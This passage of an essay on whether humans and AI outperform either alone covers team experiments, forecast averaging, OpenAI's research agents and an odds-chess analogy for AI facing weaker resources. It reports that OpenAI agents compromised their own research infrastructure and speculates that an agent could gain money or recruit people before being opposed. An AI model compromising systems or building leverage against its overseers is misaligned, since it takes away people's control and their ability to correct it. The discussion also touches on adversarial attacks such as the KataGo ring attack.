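The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results. The difference between creative tasks and decisions is more reliable.

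Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time, but their outcomes differed. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to recognize fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A correspondence player faces a similar problem in deciding when to override an engine.

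Newer systems haven't removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect among the experiments of 2022 and 2023, which might have been the start of an improvement. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI and again found that teams beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but not the better side alone (*g* = −0.35). If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a *g* of −0.35 means that a randomly chosen team outscores a randomly chosen score from the better side about 40% of the time.

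That second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Without the outlying experiments, it shrinks to −0.20. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but that comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways.

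*AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomized trials with physicians. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the other two, physicians with AI did better than those without it but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined why human-AI teams gain so little. They collected answers from over 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small language model, to questions ranging from science to spotting deception. Neither side saw the other's answers. For each question, the researchers then chose which side's answer to accept based on the confidence each had reported. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%.

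The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect choice between their answers would have scored about 78%. The people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, so the model was right and the people wrong on about 28% of the questions. Switching at random from the model's answer to a different human answer would have lost about three correct answers for every one gained. The model's confidence didn't help much, because it was about as high on wrong answers as on right ones.

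Showing people the model's two most likely answers on the hardest questions raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. That lead is negligible because the test had only 122 questions. People improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions, and they rarely caught the model's mistakes.

Choosing between answers has worked better in other cases. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the same kind of confidence rule reached 90.3%, better than either side alone. The human raters had improved with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%, and by then showing them the AI's evidence no longer helped. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, combined the chess engine Leela with Maia, a network that imitates human players, and found that the team could in principle gain a lot from the weaker partner. A weaker partner may thus have useful knowledge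 even if nobody has found a good way to decide when to rely on it.

### Averaging forecasts

Forecasts offer another way to combine judgments, because people can average probabilities but not chess moves. Suppose two forecasters' errors average out to zero over many questions, and the typical size of their errors is *a* for the better forecaster and *b* for the worse one. With the right weights, an average of the two is more accurate than the better forecaster alone if

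correlation between their errors < *a* / *b*.

A forecaster whose errors are 25% larger than another's can still improve their combined forecast if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. On questions where this holds, humans and AI together can keep outperforming either alone long after one has overtaken the other.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the AI was the weaker side. The system matched superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on a standard set of questions. It did worse than the market on harder questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, but an average of its forecasts and the market's beat the market alone. The developers tested their own system, but the result fits the formula, since a program can use information that the traders have missed.

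Combining human and machine judgment doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared human and model forecasts of how new business ventures would perform. Adding the best human's forecasts to those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and no other pairing of a person with a model did better. The people and models made their forecasts separately, so the experiment doesn't show what they could have achieved by working together.

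### Long research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Such a system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization.

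More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If the need for help arises at a constant rate, and half of all six-hour tasks need none, only about 1% of 40-hour tasks would need no help. The true figure could be higher, because some interventions may have been unnecessary, or lower, because the count leaves out tasks that failed.

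These figures suggest that AI research is in the team stage, but OpenAI did not compare the results with those of agents working without interventions, and another AI system judged whether the tasks had succeeded. The clearest sign that people still matter is that they set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, while agents did very little high-level planning. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would set its own research questions. If it could do that well, it would take over a part of the work that has no equivalent in chess, because the rules of chess already define what counts as winning.

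### Skill against a shortage of resources

Leela's blitz results after giving up its queen for a knight suggest that a much more capable agent might overcome a large shortage of resources in other contests too. Skill can make up for a lot of material when the opponent makes mistakes and has little time to avoid them.

Skill can overcome a smaller material disadvantage in slow games than in fast ones, and if the disadvantage is large enough, skill doesn't help. A player with only a king left can't win, because no sequence of legal moves lets that player give checkmate. Leela had also trained specifically for odds games, in which one side starts with fewer pieces. An agent short of money or computers might have no comparable practice, and it couldn't start again after a failed attempt.

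A more important difference is that the rules of chess also bind the side with more material. A player who is a queen ahead can't switch off the opponent, and loses by refusing to move. Outside games, the side with more resources can often do either without losing. When OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions.

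People can use this power only if they notice the problem in time and are willing to give up what the AI provides. OpenAI acted after the agents had compromised its systems. In August, it further restricted its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used to train models of that class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the company's overall training did not fall much.

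The more capable side may be able to change the rules too. Leela can't get another queen before the game, but an agent outside a game might earn money or persuade people to help it, and so reduce its disadvantage before anyone opposes it. The comparison with odds chess works best for contests that neither side can easily leave and whose rules neither side controls. A lawsuit fits this description better than a struggle over who controls a computer system, because a defendant has to respond by a deadline and can't switch off the other side's lawyer.

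### Average skill and reliability

The ring attack on KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still fail badly in situations that somebody has learned to create. Whether language models have the same weakness depends on whether reliability means rarely failing in ordinary use or also withstanding an opponent who is searching for mistakes.

In ordinary use, an AI's average score hides large differences between tasks. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 98% of one set of factual questions but only 19% of the questions in a very difficult academic test. Its confidence was also a poor guide to when it was wrong, like KataGo's estimate of its winning chances while a ring was in danger. But GPT-5-mini was wrong on almost a third of the questions used to test the teams, so its mistakes show incomplete skill more than a rare blind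 spot in a superhuman system.

People can't always make up for these mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted 92% of its wrong answers when the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% when it had one. Citations also made them much more likely to accept correct advice, so ignoring citations would have lost them some correct answers.

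Some evidence suggests that reliability improves with skill. OpenAI reports that from January to July 2026, its agents generally became more successful at research tasks at several levels of difficulty. But these results come from ordinary use, and a rising success rate there doesn't show that an attacker would find fewer weaknesses. KataGo kept getting stronger in ordinary games while new versions of the ring attack still beat it.

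The cause of KataGo's weakness may not apply to language models. Language models learn first from a wide range of human writing rather than from self-play, so their training probably leaves different gaps. Attackers may also get less practice against a language model than they had against an unchanging KataGo. A company that runs a language model on its own servers can limit repeated attempts and change the model, but it can't do either once it has released the model for anyone to download.
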